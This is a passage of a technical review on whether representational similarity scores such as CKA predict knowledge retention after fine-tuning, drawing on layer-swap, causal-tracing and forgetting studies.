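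Next, information about the relation ("is owned by") reaches the last token of the prompt, where the model produces its answer. Attention in higher layers then brings in the answer from the subject's position. The researchers established this order by blocking attention a few layers at a time. Stopping the last token from attending to the subject in the middle and upper layers cut the probability of the right answer by up to 60%. Stopping it from attending to the other words cut the probability by 35–45%, and the layers where this mattered most were earlier.

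The final step, in which attention extracts the answer, matters most for comparing models. It occurred in about 70% of the predictions, and the attention heads responsible (the separate units that make up a layer's attention) often stored links between subjects and attributes in their own weights. Suppose that training on legal contracts changes only those heads. In the layers below them, a probe would still find Corrow in Ilse Varnholt's hidden state, but the model could answer "Tarn Abbey" when asked about her home town. The change would appear only in higher layers, most clearly at the end of the question. A researcher checking for lost facts should therefore compare hidden states at the end of such questions as well as at the names.

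### Relations that the geometry records and facts that it does not

Layer geometry best records relations that sort many items into a few groups, such as an object's category. A city's country and an athlete's sport are also fairly easy to read from the hidden states. If fine-tuning destroyed the distinction between animals and tools, many pairwise similarities would change, and RSA or CKA on a suitable list of words would probably detect the change.

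Facts that link one item to one other item have much less effect. In a list of 5,000 people, Varnholt appears in 4,999 of about 12.5 million pairs, or 0.04%. Even if fine-tuning moved her hidden state to a random place, the RSA score over the whole list would hardly change. If the model lost only her home town, the score would change much less. Facts about parents and chief executives are similar, since nearly every subject has a different answer and the linear rule mostly fails to find it.

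A cluster can also remain when every fact in it is wrong. If a model matched each person with someone else's home town, sentences about home towns could still lie close together and away from sentences about employers. Such a model would get a perfect score against a reference table that records only the type of relation, like the one Gawin used.

Reversing the direction of a relation also barely changes similarity scores, at least when researchers average hidden states over a sentence. Wu and Khosla gave one model sentences such as "The president advised the doctor" and another model the same sentences with the roles reversed. The models' representations were almost as similar as when both received the original sentences. Adding or removing a negation, by contrast, lowered RSA from 0.43 to 0.18. The models were trained separately, and a probe might still have recovered who advised whom.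 But if fine-tuning led a model to confuse Varnholt's teachers with her pupils, a sentence-level similarity score would be unlikely to reveal it.

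## Which layers fine-tuning changes and whether knowledge depends on them

Early and late layers play different roles when a language model recalls a fact, so it matters which layers fine-tuning changes, as well as how much it changes them. In most comparisons, hidden states stay close to the base model's in the early layers and differ most in the late layers. But training a few early layers can make a model lose more general knowledge than training the same number of late ones. When researchers swap parts between models, they often trace a change in behaviour to the early or middle layers.

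### The usual profile

In *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Zhao, Gong and colleagues (2026) compared the base and SFT versions of Mistral-7B and four OLMo2 models, with 1, 7, 13 and 32 billion parameters. The inputs came from seven test sets, including general-knowledge questions (MMLU), school mathematics (GSM8K) and Wikipedia text. For up to 1,000 inputs per set, they averaged the hidden states over all tokens and calculated linear CKA at every layer.

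In OLMo2-32B, CKA stayed above 0.98 up to layer 56, then fell to about 0.94 at the final layer. The distance between the two models' average hidden states was below 1 for most of the network but exceeded 12 at the top. CKA centres the hidden states before comparing them, so this shift did not affect it. Part of the increase in distance may come from the hidden states of both models growing much larger in the last fifth of the layers.

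All of these scores are high, but 1,000 inputs is a small sample for layers this wide. Two noise matrices of width 4,096 would score about 0.80 by Murphy and colleagues' approximation. The chance level probably also varies with depth, since the hidden states in the last fifth of the layers occupy far fewer directions than those in the middle. How the scores change across layers is therefore more informative than their values.

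*Comparing Explanations is Not Enough, Explain the Change* (2026) reports a similar pattern in a worked example. Across 150 prompts, fine-tuning preserved the early layers, and CKA was lowest at the third-to-last layer. The profile was nearly identical with paraphrased prompts and with three different training seeds (correlation of 0.99 in both cases). The paper calls this evidence correlational, meaning it can suggest but not establish where a change in behaviour arises.

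Zhao, Ziser and Cohen (2024), in *Layer by Layer*, covered a much wider range of training data. They fine-tuned one copy of Llama 2 7B on each of more than 60 language tasks, and another copy on all the tasks together. CKA between the pretrained model and the single-task copies was high in the early layers and generally fell with depth. In the middle and upper layers, it was high for sentiment, paraphrase detection and questions answered from memory, but low for translation, summarisation and reading comprehension. Zhao, Ziser and Cohen conclude that pretraining had already encoded the tasks with high CKA well.

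The study compared the multi-task copy with the single-task copies, not directly with the base model, and used the results to divide its 32 layers into three groups: shared layers (1–9), transition layers (10–15), where task-specific information increases, and refinement layers (16–32). For many tasks, the multi-task copy was less similar to the single-task copies in layers 1–9 than the base model was. Since the single-task copies had barely changed from the base model in those layers, the multi-task copy must have changed more. Early layers can evidently change noticeably when the training data are varied enough.

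### Changes that start lower down

A low similarity score at layer 60 does not show that fine-tuning changed layer 60, because the residual stream accumulates every layer's updates. A difference from layer 5 remains at every later layer unless another update cancels it. It also changes the input to those layers, so their updates can differ even if their weights are the same. If fine-tuning changed only layer 5, every score from that layer up could fall, and the lowest might well be at the top.

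Measuring the weights avoids this problem, but the results differ between models. When Zhao, Gong and colleagues fine-tuned OLMo2-13B, its attention weights changed by about 0.05 in the early layers, and the change grew after the midpoint to more than 0.10 in the last. *L2-LoRA* (Zhang, Xie and Zhang, 2026) trained Llama2-7B on mathematics with ordinary LoRA and found substantial weight changes in the lower layers too.

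Comparing hidden states or weights does not show which changes affect the output, but swapping layers between the two models can test this. Zhao, Gong and colleagues replaced blocks of base-model layers with the matching SFT layers, and vice versa. On MMLU with OLMo2-13B, replacing the first fifth of the layers lowered accuracy by 0.001, replacing the last fifth lowered it by 0.002, and replacing middle layers raised it by 0.003. The paper reports similar patterns on other tests, but even the largest of these MMLU differences amounts to about 42 answers out of roughly 14,000, which is well within ordinary sampling error.

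The swaps show that the layers with the lowest CKA could be exchanged with almost no loss of general knowledge. Zhao, Gong and colleagues nevertheless describe the top layers as the main site of catastrophic forgetting. The swaps give little support for this because they reveal hardly any forgetting.

Larger effects appear when researchers test a behaviour that fine-tuning clearly changed. *Same Targets, Different Computation* (Zhou, 2026) tested whether the upper layers of a fine-tuned model work without its lower ones. Zhou ran the base and fine-tuned models on the same text until they preferred different next tokens, and measured the gap between the scores (logits) for those two tokens. Zhou then put the fine-tuned model's upper layers, starting about 60% of the way up, on top of the base model's lower layers, and separately on top of the fine-tuned model's own.

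Across five pairs of base and instruction-tuned models, the tuned model's upper layers moved the gap towards that model's choice by 0.76 logits when they received the base model's hidden states, and by 2.44 when they received the tuned model's. About two-thirds of their effect depended on changes in the lower layers. In OpenMath2, a version of Llama-3.1-8B trained on mathematics, the upper layers had nearly the same effect on mathematical prompts with either model's hidden states, moving the gap by 3.43 logits with the base model's and 3.28 with OpenMath2's.

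Zhou also showed that how a model learns a behaviour can affect this dependence. Two fine-tuned versions learned identical answers in formats such as JSON. One was given ordinary instructions to use each format, while the other had to learn meaningless codes for them. Learning the codes increased the upper layers' dependence on the fine-tuned lower layers by 5.56 logits in Qwen3-4B and 4.18 in Llama-3.1-8B. A fine-tuned model's late layers can therefore appear to be the source of a new behaviour even when they rely on changes in earlier layers to produce it. Those earlier changes may be too small to lower CKA much.

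Other layer swaps suggest that the effects of fine-tuning come from the early or middle layers. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) studied two models whose developers had released a checkpoint after every training stage. SFT made the models worse at judging whether a person or an AI had written a German text, and combining layers from different checkpoints showed that most of the decline came from the early layers. When post-training improved models' judgements of negated statements, the responsible weights were in the middle layers.

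*Many Biases, One Circuit* (2026) studied how cues in a prompt sway a model's answer. Copying attention patterns from one checkpoint's middle layers into another transferred 61–73% of the difference in behaviour between them. No layer set outside the identified circuit transferred much.

Preference training gave a similar result in *Alignment is Localized* (2025), which compared Llama-3.2-1B with a preference-tuned version. Inserting the tuned model's activations into the base model made preferred answers more likely, mainly when the activations came from a narrow band of middle layers, while those from early and late layers had little effect. The study tested only one pair of models, but its result is a reason not to assume that preference training acts mostly in the layers nearest the output.

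### Representational change and causal importance

In *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models*, Li, Sen and colleagues (2026) directly tested whether the layers that change most are the ones a task depends on. They fine-tuned all the weights of GPT-2 Small, Qwen2-0.5B, Llama-3.2-1B and Llama-2-7B on three tasks, with two datasets each: classifying the sentiment of reviews (SST-2 and Yelp), answering questions about a passage (SQuAD and CoQA), and translating English into French (KDE4 and Tatoeba).

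CKA between the hidden states before and after training fell most in roughly the last tenth of the layers, for every model and task. Li and colleagues also found that changes in attention patterns were spread more evenly over the network and were much larger in Llama-3.2-1B than in Llama-2-7B.

To find the important components, they used edge attribution patching, a fast approximation to activation patching. Activation patching replaces one internal value with its value from another run and measures the effect on the output. In a sentiment task, the first run might contain "a sometimes tedious film" and the second "a sometimes [mask] film". If inserting one attention head's output from the second run into the first makes the model stop predicting "negative", that head's output was important to the prediction.

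A transformer has many thousands of connections, or edges, from one component's output to a later component's input. Testing each with a separate run would be slow, so attribution patching estimates all the effects from slopes. For an edge from component $u$ to component $v$,

$$S_{u\to v}=\left|\,\mathbb{E}_x\left[\left(a_u(x)-a_u(x')\right)\cdot\nabla_v L(x)\right]\right|$$

Here $a_u(x)$ is the output of $u$ on the intact input, $a_u(x')$ is its output on the masked input, and $L$ is the lead of the right answer over the best wrong one. The gradient $\nabla_v L$ measures how fast that lead changes with the input to $v$. If masking a word changes a head's output by 0.5 in some direction and the lead changes by 2 logits per unit in that direction, the estimated effect is 1 logit. The estimate can be wrong when the relationship between the input to $v$ and the lead is strongly curved.

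Li and colleagues kept the 400 highest-scoring edges and tested them with real interventions. Using only those edges preserved at least 90% of a model's performance. Replacing their values with those from masked inputs cut performance by 79–86%, compared with 44–67% for 400 random edges. The drop from replacing random edges shows that much of the rest of the network also contributes.

Causal importance was concentrated in a few layers, often not the ones that had changed most. Li and colleagues conclude that the size of a change is only weakly related to causal importance, mainly by comparing the profiles of change and importance across layers. They also use an entropy measure to show that importance is more concentrated than change in attention, but two profiles can differ in concentration and still peak at the same layer.

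*Mechanistic Interpretability-Guided Selective Fine-Tuning of Vision-Language Models for Centimeter-Level Flood Depth Estimation* (2026) found the biggest change below the layers that encoded the task, the reverse of what the usual profile would suggest. In a model trained to estimate flood depth from photographs, CKA was lowest in layers 13–22, with a minimum of 0.395 at layer 17. Flood depth could be read from layers 23–38, where CKA had risen back to 0.68–0.78.

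The layers that change most can also be the ones that hold important information. *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (2026) compared two versions of a model that controls a robot from images and instructions. Their activations differed mainly in the final third of the layers, which also contained the spatial information that the paper linked to the robot's actions. A large change in a layer is therefore not evidence that the layer is unimportant.

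The components an old task uses are more relevant to retention than those a new task needs, which may differ. Li and colleagues took 24 pairs of dissimilar tasks, trained each model on the first task and tested it on the second. Most models lost some performance on the second task, and the paper reports larger losses where the two tasks' important edges overlapped more. The correlation was 0.5 for GPT-2 Small, but the paper's list of task pairs gives a slightly negative rank correlation, about −0.2, for Llama-2-7B. That model's largest loss, 88% on Tatoeba translation after training on SQuAD, came from the pair with the least overlap, 3.5%.

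They then intervened on the two smallest models after GPT-2, Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen2-0.5B, by freezing the components that two tasks shared and training the rest of the network on the first task. In all nine combinations, performance on the second task was better than after ordinary fine-tuning, with gains from 2.05% to 84.34% and a median of about 44%.

These gains are relative to the damaged model's score, so even a large gain can leave most of the loss. For example, Qwen2-0.5B lost 88% of its performance on KDE4 translation after training on SST-2. A relative gain of 78%, the average for that kind of pair, would raise it from 12% of the original score to only 21%. Freezing any large set of components would also limit how much the model can change. Freezing an equal number of randomly chosen components would show how much of the recovery came from the choice of components.

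None of this tests stored facts directly. The questions in SQuAD and CoQA come with a passage that contains the answer, so a model can do well on them without having stored any facts about the subject. The study is better evidence about skills than about retained facts.

### What post-training leaves in place

Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, examined facts more closely, along with truthfulness, refusal and confidence. They compared base models with SFT versions and with "instruct" models that had gone through every post-training stage. Most experiments used Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B.

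To locate facts, they used a form of causal tracing, which is activation patching applied to factual statements. They paired a true statement, "The city of Paris is in France", with a false one, "The city of Seattle is in France". After seeing four labelled examples, the model judged each statement TRUE or FALSE. They then ran the false statement again, replaced one hidden state with the matching one from the true statement, and recorded how far the model's answer moved towards TRUE. They repeated this for every layer and token to map where the relevant information was.

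The maps highlighted the subject, the object and the last token both before and after post-training. In the Llama models, the correlation between base and post-trained maps was at least 0.979 on all seven datasets. The Mistral results were similar except for one correlation of −0.08. It came from an SFT model that labeled most false statements about Spanish words TRUE, so the tracing could not work.

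These correlations show that post-training left the information in the same places, but not that it left every fact intact. Du and colleagues rescaled each map to its own range and set everything in the lower half to zero, so halving every effect in a fine-tuned model would not change its map. Each map also averages up to several hundred statements, so the model could lose the link between one city and its country without a visible change.

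Swapping hidden states between models is a stronger test. When Du and colleagues inserted the base model's hidden states for true statements into a post-trained model, the post-trained model could almost always use them. Inserting the post-trained model's hidden states into the base model often failed. Du and colleagues conclude that post-training keeps the old representations usable while developing new ones. A researcher who tested only the second direction might therefore see a failure and wrongly infer that the fine-tuned model had lost the knowledge.

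The direction that separates true from false statements also changed little. A classifier trained on the base model's hidden states worked about as well on the Llama instruct model as one trained on the instruct model's own hidden states, with differences between −2.3 and +3.8 percentage points. Adding the base model's truth direction to the post-trained models' hidden states changed their answers about as effectively as adding their own truth directions.

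Refusal was different. The instruct model refused 98% of harmful requests. Removing its own refusal direction from the hidden states cut this to 1%, but removing the base model's direction cut it only to 95%. Adding its own direction made the instruct model refuse all harmless requests, while adding the base model's direction made it refuse only 8% of them.

To study confidence, Du and colleagues examined entropy neurons, which can make a model more or less certain without changing how it ranks the possible next tokens. The base and post-trained models had largely the same entropy neurons, with similar properties, so changes in these neurons probably don't explain why the models differ in confidence.

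Post-training can evidently preserve one property of the hidden states while replacing another. CKA gives more weight to high-variance directions, so a large change in how refusal is represented could lower a layer's score even if the truth direction is intact.

### Does task knowledge move upwards?

Causal tracing has also suggested that knowledge moves during fine-tuning. Zhang and colleagues used the method's usual form. They added noise to some of the input, restored one clean hidden state at a time, and measured how much probability returned to the right answer:

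$$\mathrm{IE}_{t,\ell}=p(\text{answer}\mid\text{noisy input, clean state at token }t\text{ and layer }\ell)-p(\text{answer}\mid\text{noisy input})$$

They added these effects over the whole answer, averaged them over many examples, and calculated each layer's share of the total. For mathematics, code and commonsense reasoning, the layers with the largest shares were in the lower part of Llama2-7B. In versions trained on such tasks, including MetaMath-7B and CodeLlama-7B, they were higher up.

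This need not conflict with the stable maps that Du and colleagues found. They traced short factual statements, while Zhang and colleagues traced whole solutions to mathematical and coding problems. Zhang and colleagues also measured shares of the total effect, and the upper layers' share can rise without the lower layers' effect falling. Suppose the lower half of a model has an effect of 6 and the upper half 4. If training raises the upper half to 12, the lower half's share falls from 60% to 33%, even though its effect is still 6.

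They tested retention more directly by training only the lowest or highest layers of Llama2-7B for mathematics and freezing the rest. They then measured general knowledge with MMLU and arithmetic with AddSub.

| Layers trained | MMLU | AddSub |
|---|---|---|
| None | 43.95 | 3.29 |
| Lowest 2 | 40.37 | 3.29 |
| Lowest 4 | 41.45 | 4.05 |
| Lowest 6 | 41.71 | 11.14 |
| Highest 2 | 43.85 | 13.42 |
| Highest 4 | 43.68 | 14.68 |
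| Highest 6 | 43.88 | 17.22 |

Training only the lowest two layers lowered the MMLU score by 3.6 points and did not improve arithmetic. Training only the highest two lowered the MMLU score by 0.1 points and raised the arithmetic score by about 10. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the lower layers hold most of the pretrained knowledge. The results also fit a simpler explanation, that damage to the lower layers disrupts every layer above them, whatever those layers store. Under either explanation, the results are evidence against treating a large change in the highest layers as a sign of lost knowledge.

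The evidence is less clear in experiments by Zhao, Gong and colleagues, who measured retention by perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts a text better. They trained different fifths of OLMo2-13B's layers with LoRA and tested the model on two sets of instructions. On the first set, perplexity rose from 14.53 to 14.61 after training the lowest fifth, slightly more, to 14.65, after training the highest, and to 14.70 after training all the layers. Training two middle fifths barely changed it, at 14.54.

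These differences are about 1% or less, and perplexity on instructions is a weak test of what a model learned in pretraining. But the same study found that training the middle layers often worked best for learning a new task. In OLMo2-7B, training only the second fifth of the layers gave 37.5% accuracy on GSM8K, versus 28% for training them all. In the 1-billion-parameter model, training only the highest fifth gave 13.5%, versus 19% for all layers. So the layers whose hidden states usually change most are not always the most useful to train.

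### Why a whole-model average is hard to interpret

Averaging CKA over all layers gives every layer the same weight, although a model doesn't depend on them equally. Take three fine-tuned versions of a 32-layer model:

- One scores 0.99 in 29 layers and 0.60 in the last three.
- Another scores 0.60 in the first three layers and 0.99 in the rest.
- The third scores about 0.953 everywhere.

All three average about 0.953. The second pattern would be unusual, because a change near the bottom normally affects the layers above. However, CKA did recover at higher layers in the flood-depth model. The first model may have changed little more than how it words its answers. If the second model resembled Llama2-7B after training on its lowest layers, it could have lost general knowledge.

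The layers' similarity scores are also not independent, because a change at one layer carries forward to later layers. In a 32-layer model, a change at layer 5 can lower 28 scores, while a change of the same size at layer 30 can lower only three. The average score therefore depends on how early a change occurs, even if the early and late changes have the same effect on the answers.

Averaging over tokens hides further differences. *One Model to Translate Them All?* (2026) compared models that were each fine-tuned to translate for a different language. At layer 36, CKA between the models was often above 0.95 on source-text tokens but in some cases fell below 0.20 on translation tokens. A score pooled over both kinds of token would not describe either one accurately. The results for truth and refusal show that even at one layer and one token, a single score can combine a direction that survived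 fine-tuning with one that did not.

A developer who wants to know whether a model still links Ilse Varnholt to Corrow would learn more from the similarity scores at her name and at the end of a question about her home town than from any average. To test whether a change at either place matters, the developer could insert the base model's hidden state at that place in the fine-tuned model and see whether it then answers "Corrow".

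## How well similarity predicts retention across fine-tuning runs

Developers could use similarity scores to pick the fine-tuning run that kept the most knowledge, but only if the runs with the highest scores also retain the most. Few researchers have compared enough runs to find out. In *Diagnosing Zero-Shot Forgetting in CLIP Fine-Tuning*, Xia (2026) found that CKA ranked 48 fine-tuned image-text models by retention almost perfectly. In a small image task in *RL's Razor*, however, changes in hidden activations explained only about half of the variation in forgetting, while changes in the network's outputs explained nearly all of it.

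### What a fair test needs

A fair test of whether similarity predicts retention needs many runs with different settings. Checkpoints from a single run resemble one another, and so do runs that differ only in their random seed, so fifty such models may amount to a handful of independent observations. Retention also has to vary across runs, because if every run keeps 98–100% of the base model's accuracy, any ranking of them is mostly noise.

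The researcher should fix the score, the layer and the input sentences before looking at retention, because across only a dozen runs the best of many candidates is likely to correlate well with retention by chance. The retention tests should come from tasks not used for training or for choosing the settings. Similarity should also predict retention better than information the developer already has, such as the learning rate (which sets the size of each training step), or can easily get, such as accuracy on a few hundred old questions.

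It is important to calculate the correlation both over all runs together and within each training method, because the two can disagree completely. Here are six invented runs:

| Training method | Similarity to base model | Retention |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 0.54 | 74% |
| SFT | 0.56 | 72% |
| SFT | 0.58 | 73% |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.92 | 97% |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.94 | 95% |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.96 | 96% |

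The correlation between similarity and retention is 0.99 across all six runs but −0.5 within each method. The pooled figure reflects only the gap between the two methods, so it would mislead a developer who had already chosen SFT and wanted to pick the best run. Pooling can also hide a real relationship if a score ranks runs well within each method but the same score corresponds to different levels of retention in each.

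### Similarity after SFT and reinforcement learning

In its language-model experiments, *RL's Razor* fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct on three new tasks: mathematics, chemistry questions and calling software tools. For reinforcement learning it used GRPO, which samples a group of answers to each prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. The reward depended only on whether an answer was correct, with no explicit penalty for moving away from the base model. The researchers trained dozens of models with different settings and measured forgetting on six benchmarks of general knowledge, common sense, truthfulness, instruction following and programming. As reinforcement learning improved performance on a new task, the benchmark scores hardly changed. SFT reached similar performance on the new task only with much larger drops in the benchmark scores.

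The researchers then compared hidden representations on random Wikipedia paragraphs, which were unrelated to the new tasks. They used CKNNA, a version of CKA restricted to near neighbours, and chose SFT and reinforcement learning models with similar final accuracy on the new task. CKNNA with the base model was 0.94 after reinforcement learning and 0.56 after SFT.

This result fits the claim that similarity predicts retention, but it compares two methods, much like the gap between the two halves of the invented table. Any other difference between SFT and reinforcement learning would "predict" forgetting equally well. A proper test needs variation within each method, and training enough language models with reinforcement learning is expensive, so the researchers built a much smaller task.

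The researchers used a three-layer network that had learned to classify handwritten digits and pictures of clothing. They fine-tuned it to tell even digits from odd ones. The network still answered with a digit, but any digit of the right parity counted as correct, so many patterns of answers were equally good. They measured forgetting as the loss of accuracy on clothing. For each training method, they varied the learning rate over 15 values, along with the learning-rate schedule and the number of passes through the data. These settings allow only 60 distinct combinations, and the total of about 500 models per method includes checkpoints from partway through training.

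They fitted a quadratic curve to forgetting for each candidate predictor. R² is the share of the variation that the curve explains.

| Predictor | R² |
|---|---|
| KL divergence on the new task, forward | 0.96 |
| KL divergence on the new task, reverse | 0.93 |
| Total variation between output distributions | 0.80 |
| L2 distance between output distributions | 0.56 |
| Weight change, spectral norm | 0.58 |
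| Weight change, L2 weighted by importance to the old task | 0.58 |
| Weight change, L1 | 0.34 |
| Activation change, L2 | 0.55 |
| Activation change, L1 | 0.52 |

KL divergence measures how far apart two sets of output probabilities are. The forward version, averaged over inputs $x$ from the new task, is

$$\mathbb{E}_x\left[\sum_y \pi_0(y\mid x)\log\frac{\pi_0(y\mid x)}{\pi(y\mid x)}\right]$$

where $\pi_0$ is the base model and $\pi$ the fine-tuned one. It is large when the fine-tuned model has almost stopped giving answers that the base model considered likely. The reverse version swaps the two models.

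An R² of 0.55 is not negligible, since it would correspond to a correlation of about 0.74 in a straight-line fit. But activation change left at least 45% of the variation unexplained, compared with 4% for forward KL. The test covered only raw distances between activations, not CKA or CKNNA, so the low R² is stronger evidence against raw distance than against representational similarity in general.

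Each training objective had its own curve, which weakens the case for activation change more than the R² does. Suppose an activation change of 10 went with a loss of 3 points after reinforcement learning and 20 points after SFT. Estimating how much a model had forgotten would then require knowing the training method as well as the activation change. If activation change were the reason reinforcement learning causes less forgetting, the method would make no further difference once the activation change was known.

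When forgetting was plotted against KL, runs from reinforcement learning and from two versions of SFT, each with its own arbitrary choice of correct labels, all fell on a single curve. Activation change produced separate curves, but it may still predict forgetting well within one method, which would be enough for a developer choosing among SFT runs.

### What the oracle labels add

KL might have predicted forgetting only because reinforcement learning produces low KL and also protects old knowledge for some other reason. To test this, the researchers kept SFT but changed its labels. For each image, they calculated the fully correct distribution of answers closest to the base model's, which they call the oracle distribution, and drew the training labels from it.

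Suppose the base model sees an even digit and gives probability 0.1 to the answer 0, 0.2 to 2, 0.3 to 4, 0.1 to 6 and 0.1 to 8, which leaves 0.2 for the odd digits. The oracle distribution drops the odd digits and scales up the rest to 0.125, 0.25, 0.375, 0.125 and 0.125. One of the ordinary SFT versions labelled every even digit 0. For any distribution $q$ that gives only correct answers, the divergence from the base model, in the direction that the paper's proofs use, splits into two parts:

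$$\mathrm{KL}(q\Vert\pi_0)=\mathrm{KL}\big(q\,\Vert\,\pi_0(\cdot\mid\text{correct})\big)-\log\pi_0(\text{correct})$$

The second part is unavoidable for any model that becomes correct, and here it equals −log 0.8, or 0.22 nats. The oracle distribution has only this part. Answering 0 every time gives a total of −log 0.1, or 2.3 nats, about ten times as much for the same accuracy.

SFT on the oracle labels forgot less than reinforcement learning did. In a second experiment, SFT on answers from a network already trained with reinforcement learning matched that network's balance of learning and forgetting. SFT therefore does not have to forget more than reinforcement learning, and how much it forgets depends heavily on the answers it trains on. The experiments do not separate the effect of outputs from that of hidden representations, because labels close to what the network already predicts probably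 also require smaller changes inside it.

Reinforcement learning starts with an advantage here because it trains on the model's own current answers (on-policy training), to which the base model already assigned fairly high probability. In the chemistry task, a simpler method that sampled answers from the model and reinforced only the correct ones behaved like GRPO, while a method that contrasted correct and incorrect answers from other models behaved like SFT. The benefit therefore seems to come more from using the model's own answers than from penalizing wrong ones.

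In the language models, KL on the new task explained forgetting with an R² of 0.71. The paper attributes the weaker fit to noise in estimating KL and accuracy, noting that the errors average zero. But the errors of a least-squares curve with a constant term always average zero, so this is poor evidence of noise. The paper gives no matching R² for activation change or CKNNA in the language models, so it does not show that KL predicts forgetting better than similarity does there.

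### Later tests of the KL result

Later work has found a less consistent relationship. In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) also found that reinforcement learning forgets less than SFT, in Llama and Qwen models with up to 8 billion parameters. But across their models, methods and datasets, the correlation between KL and forgetting was only 0.52 (a linear R² of 0.27). Adding a KL penalty to reinforcement learning made little difference to forgetting in most of their settings.

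*Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (Padmanabhan, Gul and Goyal, 2026) tested the relationship while teaching models new facts from documents. It measured KL on the training domain and forgetting on tests of instruction following and mathematics.

| Model | Training documents | Instruction following | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Invented news | +0.22 | +0.54 |
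| Llama 3.1 8B | Biomedical texts | −0.54 | +0.39 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Invented news | +0.51 | +0.50 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Biomedical texts | −0.55 | −0.40 |

A negative correlation means that models with higher KL forgot less. Each correlation comes from only six models, so it would have to exceed about 0.81 in absolute value to be significant at the 5% level. None of the eight does, so the table neither confirms nor clearly refutes the KL result.

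A more direct conflict comes from *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026), which trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on science questions from the same collection that *RL's Razor* used. The model trained with reinforcement learning kept more of its old abilities than the one trained with SFT, even though its outputs had moved further from the base model's in KL divergence. Comparing two trained models isn't enough to overturn a trend across dozens, but it shows that the trend has exceptions.

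The choice of inputs may explain some of the disagreement. *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (2026) proves a bound on forgetting that uses KL on inputs from the old task:

$$|\text{change in old-task reward}|\le B\sqrt{\tfrac{H}{2}\,\overline{\mathrm{KL}}_{\text{old}}}$$

Here $B$ is the range of possible rewards, $H$ is the length of an answer in tokens, and $\overline{\mathrm{KL}}_{\text{old}}$ is the average KL per token. For rewards between 0 and 1 and answers of 200 tokens, an average KL of 0.0001 guarantees a loss of at most 0.1. At 0.01 the bound is 1, which is already the largest possible loss. KL on the new task gives no such guarantee unless the new inputs resemble the old ones. That would help explain why KL on chemistry questions or biomedical texts predicts forgetting in some settings and not in others.

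### Forty-eight fine-tuned CLIP models

The best result for CKA comes from CLIP, a model that turns images and captions into vectors in a shared space. CLIP can classify an image without further training by finding which caption of the form "a photo of a cat" has the closest vector. Xia fine-tuned CLIP's image network on satellite photographs of land use (EuroSAT) and on photographs of pet breeds, using full fine-tuning or LoRA. Xia ran each combination of dataset and method with four learning rates and three random seeds, for a total of 48 runs.

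Retention was the percentage of its original accuracy that CLIP kept on CIFAR-100, a set of everyday images in 100 classes. Xia calculated CKA on about 200 unlabelled images from the new task and averaged it over the network's 12 layers. The images used for CKA were therefore separate from those used to measure retention, as a fair test requires.

Across all 48 runs, CKA had a rank correlation of 0.960 with retention. The correlation was −0.919 for embedding drift (one minus the cosine between the old and new output vectors) and −0.84 for relative weight change. CKA did almost as well on two other retention tests, with correlations of 0.91 for pictures of food and 0.94 for drawings and other unusual renderings of objects. Using only the first four layers lowered the main correlation from 0.960 to 0.921, so the result does not depend entirely on layers next to the output.

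Xia then settled on the analysis before training another 48 models on two new datasets, textures (DTD) and traffic signs (GTSRB). In these models, CKA had a correlation of 0.952 with retention. Few studies of similarity include a check like this, which makes it unlikely that the result came from a lucky choice of similarity score.

Within a single dataset and training method, though, the average correlation fell to 0.787. The gap between methods explains part of the difference. The following table illustrates this with the configurations Xia selected by validation accuracy, one for each dataset and method, ordered by CKA.

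| New task | Method | CKA | CIFAR-100 retention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Textures | LoRA | 0.945 | 85.0% |
| Pets | LoRA | 0.935 | 97.7% |
| Land use | LoRA | 0.900 | 86.4% |
| Traffic signs | LoRA | 0.876 | 67.2% |
| Land use | Full | 0.802 | 41.2% |
| Textures | Full | 0.743 | 21.4% |
| Traffic signs | Full | 0.711 | 7.0% |
| Pets | Full | 0.676 | 21.8% |

The rank correlation is 0.86 over all eight rows, but only 0.4 within the four LoRA rows and 0.4 within the four full fine-tuning rows. Four points are too few for a reliable estimate, but clearly much of the overall agreement comes from LoRA having both higher CKA and higher retention. A given CKA also doesn't correspond to a fixed amount of retention. The pets model with full fine-tuning had lower CKA than the traffic-sign model but kept three times as much accuracy. The absolute values are also hard to interpret, because this version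 of CLIP has layers 768 wide, and with 200 images two noise matrices of that width would score about 0.79 by Murphy and colleagues' approximation.

Pooling can also understate how well a score predicts retention. Xia's original candidate was the change in how widely the network spreads its attention over an image. Within each combination of dataset and method, this change correlated strongly with retention (average absolute correlation 0.860). But the correlation was positive in some groups and negative in others, so it was only 0.361 when all 48 runs were pooled.

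Xia estimated the uncertainty in these differences with a bootstrap, which repeatedly resamples the data and recalculates the result. Xia resampled the 16 configurations rather than the 48 runs because the three seeds in each configuration are not independent. CKA was better than the attention measure by 0.601 (95% interval 0.149 to 0.948), but it was not clearly better or worse than embedding drift or weight change. The study therefore shows that a measure of how much the model has changed can predict forgetting well, but not that CKA is the best such measure.

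A developer choosing at random among the land-use runs within two points of the best validation accuracy would have kept 41.2% of the old accuracy on average. Choosing by CKA would have kept 50.1%, and choosing by embedding drift would have kept 56.9%. Both measures beat a random choice, but by less than a correlation of 0.96 suggests, because the runs a developer would seriously consider are more alike than the full set.

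CKA after the first of six passes through the data predicted final retention as well as CKA at the end, with a correlation of 0.959. The order of the runs hardly changed after that first pass. By then, the learning rate was near its peak and the typical run had made 40% of its total weight change. An early warning could let a developer stop a bad run. With a longer warm-up, during which the learning rate rises slowly, CKA after the first pass might predict retention less well. Testing the models on 1,000 labelled CIFAR-100 images after the first pass gave a slightly higher correlation, 0.967, but required labels from the benchmark whose results Xia was predicting.

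Xia also averaged the pretrained model's weights equally with those of the fully fine-tuned land-use model. Retention rose from 43.9% to 90.8%, while accuracy on the new task was still 94.5%. Moving the weights back towards the pretrained model evidently restores much of what fine-tuning removed, but it changes both the hidden representations and the outputs, so the result does not show which change was responsible for the recovery.

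### Learning rate as a common cause

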